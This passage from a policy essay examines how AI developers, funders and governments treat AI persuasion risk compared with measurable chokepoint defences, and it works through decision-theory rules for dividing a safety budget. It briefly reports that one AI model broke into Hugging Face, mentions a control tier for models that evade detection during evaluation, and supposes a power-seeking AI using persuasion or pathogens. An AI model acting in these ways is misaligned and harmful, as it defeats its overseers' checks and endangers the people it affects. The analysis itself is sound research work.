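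Google DeepMind set a threshold for persuasion although there was still no agreed measure of a society's resistance to it. The company left the meaning of words such as "substantially" and "severe" to its own judgment. A developer can therefore decide to accept the difficulty of measurement, as OpenAI does with self-improvement.

### The EU brought manipulation back

Google DeepMind's threshold came two months after the final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so regulation may have influenced it. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, some members of the European Parliament worried that the code's latest draft had made testing for risks to democracy optional, as Goldman and Kahn reported.

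The final version is stricter. Companies must always assess their most capable models for four risks: harmful manipulation, CBRN threats, cyber offense and loss of control. It also calls for model evaluations and measurable risk tiers.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company meets this code and a California law on frontier AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk, but sets no tiers for it.

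| Risk | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Listed under CBRN, but the tiers mostly concern biology and chemistry |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, several related risks in research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
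| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Listed, with no tiers |

The new framework makes it possible to separate two explanations, low severity and difficulty of assessment, that were hard to tell apart in 2025. Its definition of a systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can rely less on the argument that manipulation isn't severe enough. The reasons it now gives have more to do with assessment. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but not for this one.

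Even so, OpenAI doesn't say that measurement is the whole problem. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to manipulation than testing before it. It also published its tiers for loss of control, even though it calls most of them exploratory. One of those tiers describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and such a model would be hard to evaluate.

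OpenAI could have written similar provisional tiers for manipulation. For example, a model might enter the first tier when it is as persuasive as an ordinary online worker, the second when it matches a professional canvasser, and the third when it beats elite debaters. Researchers could test for each tier with existing methods. But AI has already passed all three in short text conversations, so OpenAI would have to say whether a model in the top tier was too dangerous to release. The experiments can't show whether it is, which may be why the company prefers to have no tiers.

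This probably does not satisfy the EU code, which calls for measurable tiers. But the published framework is only a public summary, and the full version may contain more.

OpenAI seems to have put manipulation back into its published frameworks because of law, not because of a new evaluation. The company did not announce a breakthrough in measurement, and it was still looking for a method when it listed the risk. A simple streetlight explanation would predict the opposite order, with companies taking an interest after somebody finds a good measure.

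### The rewritten framework has yet to appear

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework with help from outside organizations. It was still applying the existing version in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. By early December it did not seem to have published the new version, so there is no sign yet of how the rewrite will treat persuasion.

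Both events behind the rewrite concerned computer security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the evidence about Astra and an incident in which one of its models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023.

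The episode illustrates how a measured risk can attract more attention over time, whatever the original reason for measuring it. OpenAI had defined a critical level for cybersecurity, so evidence that Astra might have reached it led to a decision. The company also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing power they need by about 20%, according to The Next Web. The framework had no threshold for persuasion, so Astra would not have crossed one even if it had been twice as persuasive as any earlier model.

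The new version may help decide between the explanations. If OpenAI restores persuasion after adopting a better evaluation and keeps its definition of severe harm, that would support the measurement explanation. If it restores persuasion because it has broadened the definition to include, for example, damage to elections, its stated reason in 2025 was probably sincere. If manipulation remains only in the framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators, OpenAI probably keeps it there only because of the law.

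## Do funders and governments favor chokepoints because the results can be counted?

Selection criteria and calls for proposals are a good place to look for a stated preference for countable results. Major funders of AI safety rarely demand measured outcomes, but some want work whose success they can recognize or track, which could put defenses against persuasion at a disadvantage. However, when the US government dropped most of its work on disinformation in 2025, its officials mainly cited free speech.

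### What grantmakers ask for

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety work, chooses causes and grants by their importance, neglectedness (whether a problem already gets enough attention and money) and tractability (whether more money is likely to bring progress). None of these criteria requires measurement. According to the funder's *Hits-Based Giving*, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is no more promising than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and requiring strong evidence would rule out most novel work.

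The organization does have a less demanding standard. It tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs," and it turns a project down if its staff aren't sure what success would look like. A course that teaches people to question chatbots has legible outputs, because the organizers can count how many people finish it. It is less clear whether staff could say what success would look like, because researchers disagree about which kinds of persuasion are manipulative.

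*Hits-Based Giving* also gives a reason to prefer safer grants. The staff suspect that their estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, so they may favor a lower-risk grant over a riskier one with a higher estimated value. This preference would usually count against work on resilience to persuasion. It isn't measurability bias if estimates for hard-to-measure work really are inflated more often, but checking that would require the missing measurements.

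Measured results played little part in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Its six subject areas included law, international governance and threat modeling, where progress is about as hard to count as it is against persuasion. Assessors looked first at whether a project had a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, then at the applicants' track record and judgment. None of the six areas was devoted to public resistance to persuasion. The stated limit on scope was severity, as the call was open only to work with major relevance to global catastrophic risks.

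Measurement could matter more when a grant comes up for renewal. Coefficient Giving typically starts a new grantee with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and considers renewing the grant, possibly at a larger scale, once it has more evidence of success. Suppose it gives two groups $500,000 each. A year later, one reports that 30 more DNA suppliers screen their orders, and the other reports that it held 30 workshops on AI persuasion. If Coefficient Giving then doubles the first grant and ends the second, it will favor screening even though it originally funded both groups equally. Comparing renewal rates for the two kinds of work would show whether this happens, but no funder seems to have published rates that allow the comparison.

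Smaller funders use similar criteria. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include a project's importance to society, its feasibility and whether someone else would soon do the work anyway. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, a 2026 announcement, promises early, fast funding that is "tolerant of failure," mostly for technical AI safety and AI governance. Measurement could still influence such funders, because an assessor who can't tell whether anyone is making progress on a problem may judge the problem intractable or a project to address it infeasible.

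### A measurable field that lost its fund

In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on a mix of work that has an accepted score and work that doesn't. The work with an accepted score was AI that makes better forecasts. The rest was closer to epistemic resilience, and included fact-checking tools, tests of whether a model can detect claims written to mislead, and experiments on whether people come away from a conversation with an AI better informed.

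Forecasters can be graded with proper scoring rules, under which reporting an honest probability gets the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of occurring, someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while someone who exaggerates and says 90% can expect 0.25. Researchers who study sound reasoning have no equally accepted way to score it.

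Coefficient Giving expected to fund more forecasting projects than reasoning projects, as the measurement explanation would predict. It said this was because it felt more confident about its vision for forecasting, and that this might change. Having a good way to score forecasts may have contributed to that confidence.

Later events fit the explanation less well. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposed projects than planned. It closed the fund on March 30, though it continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds. The fund's page gives no reason, so the closure shows only that an excellent measure was not enough to keep the fund open.

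The call also describes a measurability bias in AI companies. Coefficient Giving expected them to improve their models largely through easy-to-measure tasks of clear economic importance, and it wanted to fund qualities they might neglect. A funder that knows about the streetlight effect can deliberately spend against it, and can also fund new ways to measure. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the organization published a *Request for Proposals* for better capability evaluations. It argued that existing evaluations were not on track for the role people expected them to play, and it asked for new benchmarks related to catastrophic risk.

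### Harms that Britain thinks it can track

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closest to stating a preference for measurable problems. AISI says its resilience team focuses on harms "we believe we can feasibly track, monitor, and mitigate against." The harms must also be serious and made possible by current or near-term AI.

The team did not choose chokepoints. Its four starting priorities include overreliance on AI in systems such as energy grids, and emotional dependence on AI companions. Nobody can count emotional dependence the way a supplier counts orders, so the team seems to interpret "track" fairly loosely. The condition may still steer it away from slower and vaguer harms, such as a gradual loss of public judgment.

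UK AISI as a whole works both on risks that are easier to measure and on risks that are harder to measure. Its six areas of risk include human influence and societal resilience as well as cyber misuse and dual-use science, and it says the list may change with the severity and prevalence of the risks. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence among the subjects of two years of testing. The institute also took part in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a government has paid for some of the best measurements of AI persuasion. It did so even though ministers had promised in February 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, that it would not focus on freedom of speech.

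Britain has also paid outside researchers to work on resilience. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* promised priority to "concrete, actionable approaches," and UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, chosen from more than 300 applications. A concrete project need not be measurable. For example, a hospital can plan how to keep running when its AI system fails even if nobody can say how many deaths the plan will prevent.

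Some of this money was for measurement itself. According to UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the program aimed to understand and anticipate risks as well as reduce them. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024) lists tools for monitoring such risks first among its suggestions to applicants.

### Choosing chips because they can be counted

Advocates of controls on computing power, or "compute," openly cite measurability as a reason for them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute matters because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and that governments can control it for four reasons. Large data centers are detectable. Governments can deny people access to physical chips in a way they can't with an algorithm. A few companies dominate the supply chain.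 Finally, compute is quantifiable, since engineers can state fairly objectively how many operations a chip performs per second.

Under a 2023 executive order, US developers had to notify the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At their combined rate of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, a training run would take about 289 days to cross the threshold. With 100,000 chips, it would take 29 days. An official who knows how many chips a company has can tell roughly which models it can train.

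Officials can't enforce a limit on computing operations unless someone can count them. A similar law couldn't require campaigners to report after persuading a million people, because no one could count them. A government that prefers compute controls because they are enforceable expects them to reduce risk more, so its preference isn't measurability bias. It would become bias if officials learned that another control would reduce risk more but kept favoring compute controls because they liked having a number to report.

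Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Researchers may find ways to make models much more capable with little extra compute, and better tests of capability could eventually allow more precise rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts these limits too, but says that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. Using a proxy because it is available is reasonable for a duty to register, where a badly placed threshold means some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A ban based on the same proxy would need much more careful justification.

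The number did not protect the rule, in any case. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### Who loses when governments demand evidence

Casper and colleagues also argue more generally that a demand for evidence favors some risks over others. They say most of AI's effects on society are hard to predict in a laboratory, so policymakers who act only on existing evidence will neglect some problems merely because they are hard to study. Their example is prejudice in language models. Developers can easily spot a model that insults a demographic group and train it to stop, but the model may still associate that group with less flattering ideas, which is harder to detect.

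Demands for evidence can also count against work on the dangers that chokepoints guard against. The best-known demand in their article concerned SB 1047, a bill passed by California's legislature in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks. Members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for an approach based on empirical evidence. Persuasion might meet that standard better than pathogens, because foreign governments have run influence operations and thousands of people have taken part in experiments on persuasion by AI, while nobody is known to have built a bioweapon with an AI's help.

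A demand for evidence therefore favors defenses against harms that have already happened over defenses against those that have not. It does not consistently favor chokepoints. Casper and colleagues compare this focus on past harms to the case of the Challenger space shuttle, whose nine successful launches helped engineers discount warnings before the tenth.

Their article makes an argument with examples but does not test whether measurability changed anyone's budget. They also suspect that some calls for evidence are a way to delay regulation, as they were in debates about tobacco. If so, better measurement would only lead to a new objection.

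They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as reporting requirements, because a lack of evidence is a poor reason to delay gathering it. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU required developers to monitor and report on how people use their models after release. Such reports could provide information about persuasion in everyday use that laboratory tests cannot.

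### Other reasons to prefer chokepoints

Four other explanations could account for more spending on chokepoints, and each has some evidence behind it.

Pathogens and cyberattacks may simply do more harm than AI persuasion. Coefficient Giving's focus on catastrophic risks only reflects this reasoning. The argument is weaker for anyone who worries mainly about a misaligned AI gaining power, because the AI could use persuasion to get help with everything else.

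Defenses against persuasion may also work less well than chokepoints. The online games that teach people about misinformation have shown slight benefits at best, and researchers disagree about whether they have any. A funder who gives them little money for that reason is following the evidence. However, this explanation is hard to distinguish from a measurement problem, because the tests are weak and could make a useful defense look ineffective.

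Chokepoints usually have agencies and industries behind them. The US Commerce Department licenses chips, NIST will verify DNA screening software, and the companies that make the software want customers. Resilience rarely has such an obvious owner. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, says that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government can all contribute to it. When the work is shared this widely, nobody in particular asks for the budget. Jackson also says that policy debates concentrate on the race to develop advanced AI and treat resilience only as a matter of safety, when it could also help a country compete. A country can give the job to a single agency, as Sweden did in 2022 when it set up its Psychological Defence Agency to counter foreign influence and strengthen the public's resistance to it.

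The last explanation is that speech is politically and legally contested. When a government office labels a claim as disinformation, critics may accuse the office of censorship, sometimes correctly.

These explanations predict different things, at least if each is taken as the whole story.

| Explanation | Extra hospital capacity | Vetting of laboratory staff | Persuasion defenses after a good new measure | Persuasion defenses after a change of government |
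|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results can be counted | Well funded | Poorly funded | More money | No change |
| Physical attacks do more harm | Well funded | Well funded | No change, unless the measure reveals greater harm | No change |
| Persuasion defenses work less well | Funded if it works | Funded if it works | More money only if the results are good | No change |
| Agencies and industries ask for money | Well funded, since hospitals have both | Well funded, since security agencies want it | Little change | Little change while the agencies survive |
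| Speech is contested | Well funded | Well funded | Little change | Large change |

Hospital capacity can provide evidence against the measurement explanation but can hardly confirm it, because most competing explanations predict the same result. Vetting and a change of government are better tests of which explanation is right.

### The American closures

In the United States, three federal offices that countered foreign influence shut down around the change of government in January 2025. Congress let the legal authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, expire in December 2024. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of abuse. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, saying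 it had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had helped to silence Americans.

In April the National Science Foundation also announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights, and it terminated many existing grants.

All of this followed a change in the party in power, not a change in measurement. Researchers could measure discernment somewhat better in 2025 than in 2022 because they now had the MIST and the Truth Quest survey. Trump signed an order against "federal censorship" on the first day of his second term, but the dispute was older than that. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed their claims in 2024 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

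Poor measurement may have made the closures easier. Defenders of the Global Engagement Center had no figure for how much propaganda it had defeated. But good figures might not have helped. In the same months the administration canceled most programs at USAID, the foreign aid agency, including some of its work against malaria, for which researchers have fairly good estimates of the lives saved per dollar.

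One official statement supports the measurement explanation, but it supports the political explanation at least as well. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." A demonstrable risk is close to a measurable one. But Lutnick also complained in the same statement that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship, which fits the political explanation.

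The White House's AI Action Plan, published a month later, told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guide to managing AI risks. It also said that federally funded institutions should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers with robust screening. This contrast fits every explanation in the table. The plan's support for one kind of epistemic defense, better ways for courts to recognize deepfake evidence, is more informative. Deepfake detection is easier to score than public resilience, which favors the measurement explanation. But it is also useful to judges of either party and doesn't require officials to evaluate anyone's opinions.

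### Europe made the opposite choice

In November 2025 the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections, independent media and public debate from foreign interference. It includes a network of fact-checkers, more media literacy education, and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience where EU countries can share expertise and warnings. The Commission had no better measure of public resistance to persuasion than the Americans.

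A lack of measurement therefore can't by itself explain the American closures. Europe and the United States differ in other ways too. Russia is a closer threat to Europe, and in December 2024 a Romanian court had annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a covert online campaign for the winner. EU law also gives governments more room to regulate platforms than the First Amendment does. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

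The Shield is better evidence of intentions than of spending, because it is mostly a plan to coordinate existing work and has no single budget. The Commission has separately proposed about €8.6 billion for AgoraEU, a program for 2028 to 2034, but that money would also fund films, culture and civil rights, and it is unclear how much would go to resisting persuasion.

A smaller EU program covers both persuasion and chokepoint risks, so it allows a closer comparison. In 2025 the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, invited bids worth about €9 million for help in assessing the risks of such models. The tender had separate lots for harmful manipulation, CBRN threats, cyber offense and loss of control. The office was willing to pay for tests of manipulation while good ones were still scarce, probably because it needed them to enforce the law. The Commission's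 structural indicators for disinformation also followed a political commitment, the Code of Practice. In both cases politicians decided that the problem mattered before they paid people to measure it.

### Does countable resilience get money?

The main US program that prepares hospitals for emergencies received about $500 million a year in the early 2000s and about $300 million in the early 2020s, before adjusting for inflation. Hospital beds, ventilators and trained staff are easy to count, so this decline is evidence against the idea that countability attracts money. Similarly, Coefficient Giving supported advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, but most of the proposed funding was never authorized, despite early momentum.

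The results of outbreak detection can also be counted. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) calls for US law to set standards for how much of the country biological monitoring must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. It also proposes a trust fund with several years of funding that would increase automatically in an emergency. The need for such a fund suggests that measurable targets don't reliably attract steady funding.

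These examples count against the simple claim that countable work is well funded, but they do not show that it is funded worse than chokepoints of equal value. DNA screening is cheap compared with hospitals, so a small budget may be all it needs, and nobody seems to have worked out what share of its useful budget each kind of work receives. There are also no comparable figures for backup systems, which companies mostly pay for themselves.

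### Does uncountable chokepoint work go without?

Vetting insiders is a chokepoint defense whose benefit is hard to measure. Someone who wants to steal a pathogen or an AI model may first need a job at the laboratory that holds it, so the employer can stop him by checking applicants. But the employer rarely learns how many of the people it rejected would have done harm, or how many dangerous people never applied.

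Governments pay for vetting even though its results are hard to count. In 2011 the US government spent over $1 billion on more than two million background investigations, which would be hard to explain if funding depended mainly on measurable outcomes. There seem to be no published figures on vetting for AI companies and DNA suppliers, so we can't yet test this explanation on the defenses where a test would be most useful.

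Nuclear deterrence is a larger example of the same kind. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Their main purpose is to deter attacks, and no one can count the attacks they have deterred. Basic research also gets public money without a forecast of its results. National Science Foundation reviewers judge proposals by their intellectual merit and broader impacts, and Congress usually gives the agency roughly $9 billion a year to spend this way.

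All three produce something countable, namely investigations, warheads and scientific papers, and a defender of the measurement explanation could point to this. But courses on resisting persuasion also produce countable outputs, so epistemic resilience should have little trouble getting money if such outputs are enough. If funders instead insist on measured outcomes, nuclear deterrence and DNA screening should both have a great deal of trouble.

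A weaker version of the explanation could still be true, in which funders favor work when they can easily believe that its output leads to safety. Most people can see how a missile might discourage an attack or how screening an order might stop a poisoner. It is harder to see how a workshop would prevent an AI from turning a population against its own government. But in that case, funders' beliefs about how a defense works matter more than the number of outputs, and those beliefs may be correct.

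### Does money follow new metrics?

No study seems to have compared budgets for epistemic resilience before and after a new measure appeared, which would be the most direct test of the measurement explanation. The few relevant events are hard to interpret. American funding fell soon after the MIST and Truth Quest became available, but politics probably overwhelmed any effect these measures had. European officials decided to act before they began paying for measures.

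Money has followed attacks much more visibly than it has followed countable results. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, US biodefense spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. Fear seems to have driven both this increase and the grants to fire departments after September 11, which fits the explanation based on severity better than the one based on measurement.

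Without waiting for a new metric or an attack, a funder could test whether its reviewers prefer countable results. It could take proposals it has already decided on and show new reviewers two versions of each. One version might promise to train every teacher in a county to recognize AI persuasion, and the other to train "all 4,200 teachers." Both would state the size of the county. Since the project would be the same, a higher score for the version with the number would be good evidence of that preference. Detecting a rise in approval from 40% to 50% would take about 390 reviews of each version. With three reviewers per proposal, the 300 applications that AISI received would have been enough.

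## How should money be divided when only one side can be measured?

A funder has to set a budget before anyone finds a good measure of epistemic resilience, and withholding the money is also a decision. Decision theorists have several rules for this kind of uncertainty, and they lead to different choices.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend (all figures here are invented). It is sure that a chokepoint program removes 10 units of risk per million dollars. It thinks a resilience program has a 60% chance of removing 2 units per million and a 40% chance of removing 25, which gives an expected value of 11.2. Assume for now that each program's last million does as much good as its first (constant returns), and that neither program affects how well the other works (independence).

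The example is generous to the chokepoint program, because no real foundation knows how much risk its screening has removed.

### The case for work that can be checked

If a funder can measure results, it can find failing programs, as researchers did with the London smoke alarms, and stop paying for them. A program that nobody can check might fail for years without anyone noticing.

Being able to stop funding projects that fail can be worth more than a higher average. Suppose the 10 units are an average, because half of all chokepoint projects remove 20 units per million and the other half remove none. After a year the foundation can tell which projects worked, so it keeps those and replaces the rest with new ones, which again have an even chance of working. The expected result rises from 10 units in the first year to 15 in the second. The resilience program stays at 11.2, because the foundation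 has learned nothing about it. Over two years, the chokepoint projects remove an expected 25 units for each million spent per year, and the resilience program removes 22.4.

Rough estimates also tend to be too high for whichever option looks best. The charity evaluator GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. A beer-rating site that GiveWell describes corrects for this by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the new restaurant would fall to 3.97 stars and the older one only to 4.70.

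The resilience program's 11.2 may need a similar correction. If comparable programs remove 5 units per million on average, the corrected figure drops below 10, and the program falls behind, once that average gets more than about 19% of the weight. GiveWell's model gives each figure less weight the more uncertain it is. Under that model, the program would fall behind if the typical error in its estimate were more than about half as large as the typical difference between such programs. Estimates for untested work could easily have errors that large.

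GiveWell also worries about incentives. If donors give to whichever charity has the highest estimate, however shaky, a charity gains nothing by publishing details that might show it achieves less than its theory predicts.

### Where the case breaks down

This correction applies to raw estimates. If the staff who settled on 40% had already considered how such programs usually turn out, correcting the figure again would count the same doubt twice.

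A preference for good evidence can also become a rule that counts unproven benefits as zero. A foundation that ranked programs by proven results would choose the chokepoint program in the example. It would make the same choice even if the resilience program's higher figure were 250 units instead of 25, which would raise that program's average to about 101, ten times the chokepoint program's.

Pritchett (2019) makes a similar complaint about randomized trials in development economics. He argues that national development, including a more productive economy and a more capable state, has reduced poverty by orders of magnitude more than better-tested programs could at best. But a donor also needs to know how much a grant can do to bring about such changes, and can't infer that from the size of the gains.

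Coefficient Giving cites unconventional philanthropic bets that succeeded, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, now credited with saving about a billion people from starvation. Because these examples were chosen for their success, they don't show how often such bets fail. Coefficient Giving also lists disappointments of its own, including work on gene drives against malaria that has advanced the science but hasn't yet saved lives.

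The case for measurable work is much weaker when the measure is only an output. If the foundation could see how many orders each project screened but not whether the screening worked, it couldn't tell the projects that remove 20 units from those that remove none. It would have no reason to replace any of them, so the expected result in the second year would stay at 10.

### What each rule recommends

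A funder who maximizes expected value would give the whole $10 million to resilience, for an expected 112 units instead of 100. This choice is sensitive to the estimated chance that the resilience program removes 25 units. The program is better only if that chance is above about 35%, so an adviser who put it at 33% would give the entire budget to the other option.

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst result is best. It favors the chokepoint program, which never removes fewer than 10 units, while the resilience program might remove only 2.

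A third rule, minimax regret, is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines regret as the gap between what a choice achieves and the best the funder could have achieved had it known the truth. If a share *x* of the money goes to resilience and the program works poorly, the regret is 8*x* per million, because each million would have removed 8 more units at the chokepoint. If the program works well, the regret is 15(1 − *x*). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

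8*x* = 15(1 − *x*), so *x* = 15/23, or about 65%.

| Choice | If resilience works poorly | If it works well | Expected result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the chokepoint | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| All to resilience | 2 | 25 | 11.2 | 8 |
| 65% to resilience | 4.8 | 19.8 | 10.8 | 5.2 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 10 | 25 | 16 | 0 |

All figures are units of risk removed per million dollars. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a general formula for the worst-case regret under the best split, which is the product of the two possible regrets divided by their sum. Here that is 8 × 15 / 23, or about 5.2. If a funder had to choose a single program, the lowest achievable worst-case regret would be 8.

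Manski argues for splitting the budget because it limits the damage from both possible mistakes. In the example, splitting lowers the expected result of the whole budget by only about 4 units out of 112.

But minimax regret ignores probabilities. The resilience program's share would still be 65% if it had only a 1% chance of working well, although it would then remove just 2.2 units per million on average. The rule also depends heavily on the best case. An applicant who convinced the foundation that the program might remove 100 units instead of 25 would raise the program's share to 92%. Manski presents the rule as an option for people who don't find any probabilities credible. The foundation has little reason to use it if it trusts its 40% estimate, and more reason if it made up that number because a form required one.

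### What a better measure would be worth

If the foundation could learn the resilience program's true figure before spending anything, it would fund resilience if the figure was 25 and the chokepoint if it was 2. It could then expect to remove 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 units per million dollars, 4.8 more than it can expect now. A study that revealed the figure would be worth up to $3 million of the $10 million budget, because the remaining $7 million would then remove an expected 112 units, as many as the full budget would without the study.

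A real trial can give the wrong answer. Suppose it gives the right one 80% of the time, whichever figure is true. The expected result after seeing the trial is then 13.84 units per million, so the trial is worth at most about $1.9 million. If it is right less than 56% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the foundation would still choose resilience even after a result unfavorable to resilience.

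Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as researchers collect more data, from identification problems, which would remain even with unlimited data. Testing a million people instead of a thousand would give a more precise discernment score, but it wouldn't show how much a higher score protects a country from a real campaign. If no feasible study could show that, the 4.8 units can't be gained. Before paying for a study, a foundation should therefore ask which result would change its budget.

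A useful study could still be worth more than any one foundation would pay. If five foundations each had $10 million and faced the same choice, a perfect answer would be worth 48 units to each and 240 in total.

### When returns fall or programs interact

Constant returns lead an expected-value funder to spend everything on one program. Manski shows that such a funder may split the money when the value of the results isn't proportional to their size. Suppose each program does half as much good per dollar after its first $5 million. Spending $5 million on each then removes an expected 106 units, while spending everything on resilience removes only 84. In that case, the foundation should divide its money evenly even if it doesn't consider regret.

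Returns can also rise with spending, which is an argument against splitting. In the IFP model of DNA screening, getting more suppliers to screen does little until more than half of them do. If the chokepoint program needed $4 million before it had any effect, the 35% it would get under minimax regret would be wasted. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, argues for splitting except when fixed costs are large or a moral rule forbids one of the options. The second exception might apply to someone who thinks a government should never try to shape how citizens judge political claims.

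Programs may also interact because attackers can choose their route. Suppose an AI seeking power could use either a pathogen or persuasion, and would succeed 90% of the time by either route. Each $1 million spent defending a route lowers the chance of success by that route by 5 percentage points. If the foundation spends all $10 million on screening, the AI switches to persuasion and still succeeds 90% of the time. If it spends $5 million on each defense, the AI's chance of success falls to 65% by either route. The foundation has no such reason to balance its defenses against an attacker who can't switch, such as a lone biologist with no talent for persuasion.

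### Reserving a share of the budget

A funder can set aside money for hard-to-measure work so that the work doesn't have to compete with screening every year. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to divide its money into "buckets," each with its own standard for judging grants. Around 2018, it expected to put at least half of its money into work on the long-term future, and at least $50 million a year each into policy and scientific research. The bucket with the best-measured results, "straightforward charity," would be one of the smaller ones, with about 10% of the money going to GiveWell's recommendations.

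Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes a similar approach, in which the funder now divides its money among four broad views of how to do good. Evidence and measurable gains generally take priority only in the view focused on global health and wellbeing.

Fixed shares can waste money. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, a forum post about Open Philanthropy's approach, argues that fixed shares lead a funder to value the same thing differently in different buckets. For example, the resilience fund might support a project that removes 3 units per million dollars while the chokepoint fund rejects one that removes 9. Moving a million dollars from the resilience fund to the chokepoint fund would then remove 6 more units.

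Coefficient Giving's main answer is that some values, such as the welfare of chickens and that of people, have no common scale. This answer is weak for screening and resilience, because both are supposed to reduce the same risk. Coefficient Giving's practical arguments fit better. They are that each area has a limited number of very good opportunities, and that a funder already working in both can shift money quickly when new evidence appears. Open Philanthropy also considered moving money from one bucket to another when the second had an exceptional opportunity, which would prevent some of the waste.

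A reserved share may be most useful for what funders learn from it. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that institutions that favor the status quo can keep a society from learning whether new policies work. A foundation that never funds resilience programs, or funds them without testing them, will know as little about them in ten years as it does now.

### Expert judgment and audits

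Someone still has to supply the 40% estimate. A foundation could ask several experts for private estimates, have them explain their differences, let them revise, and take the median. Open Philanthropy considered a process like this for its staff. Asking directly whether the chance is above or below 35% would help, since a disagreement between 50% and 70% wouldn't affect an expected-value decision.

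The experts may all be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates of how much risk a program removed. But their forecasts on related questions can be checked, such as whether a course will raise discernment scores six months later. Coefficient Giving already has staff forecast the odds that grants will succeed and tracks those forecasts. A good record on such questions is some reason to trust an expert's risk estimates, but only if the same skills apply to both.

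A funder can also audit how grantees work, checking that the workshops took place, that the tests used fresh headlines and that the grantees published their failures. This would catch fraud and carelessness, but it would miss a well-run program that doesn't work.

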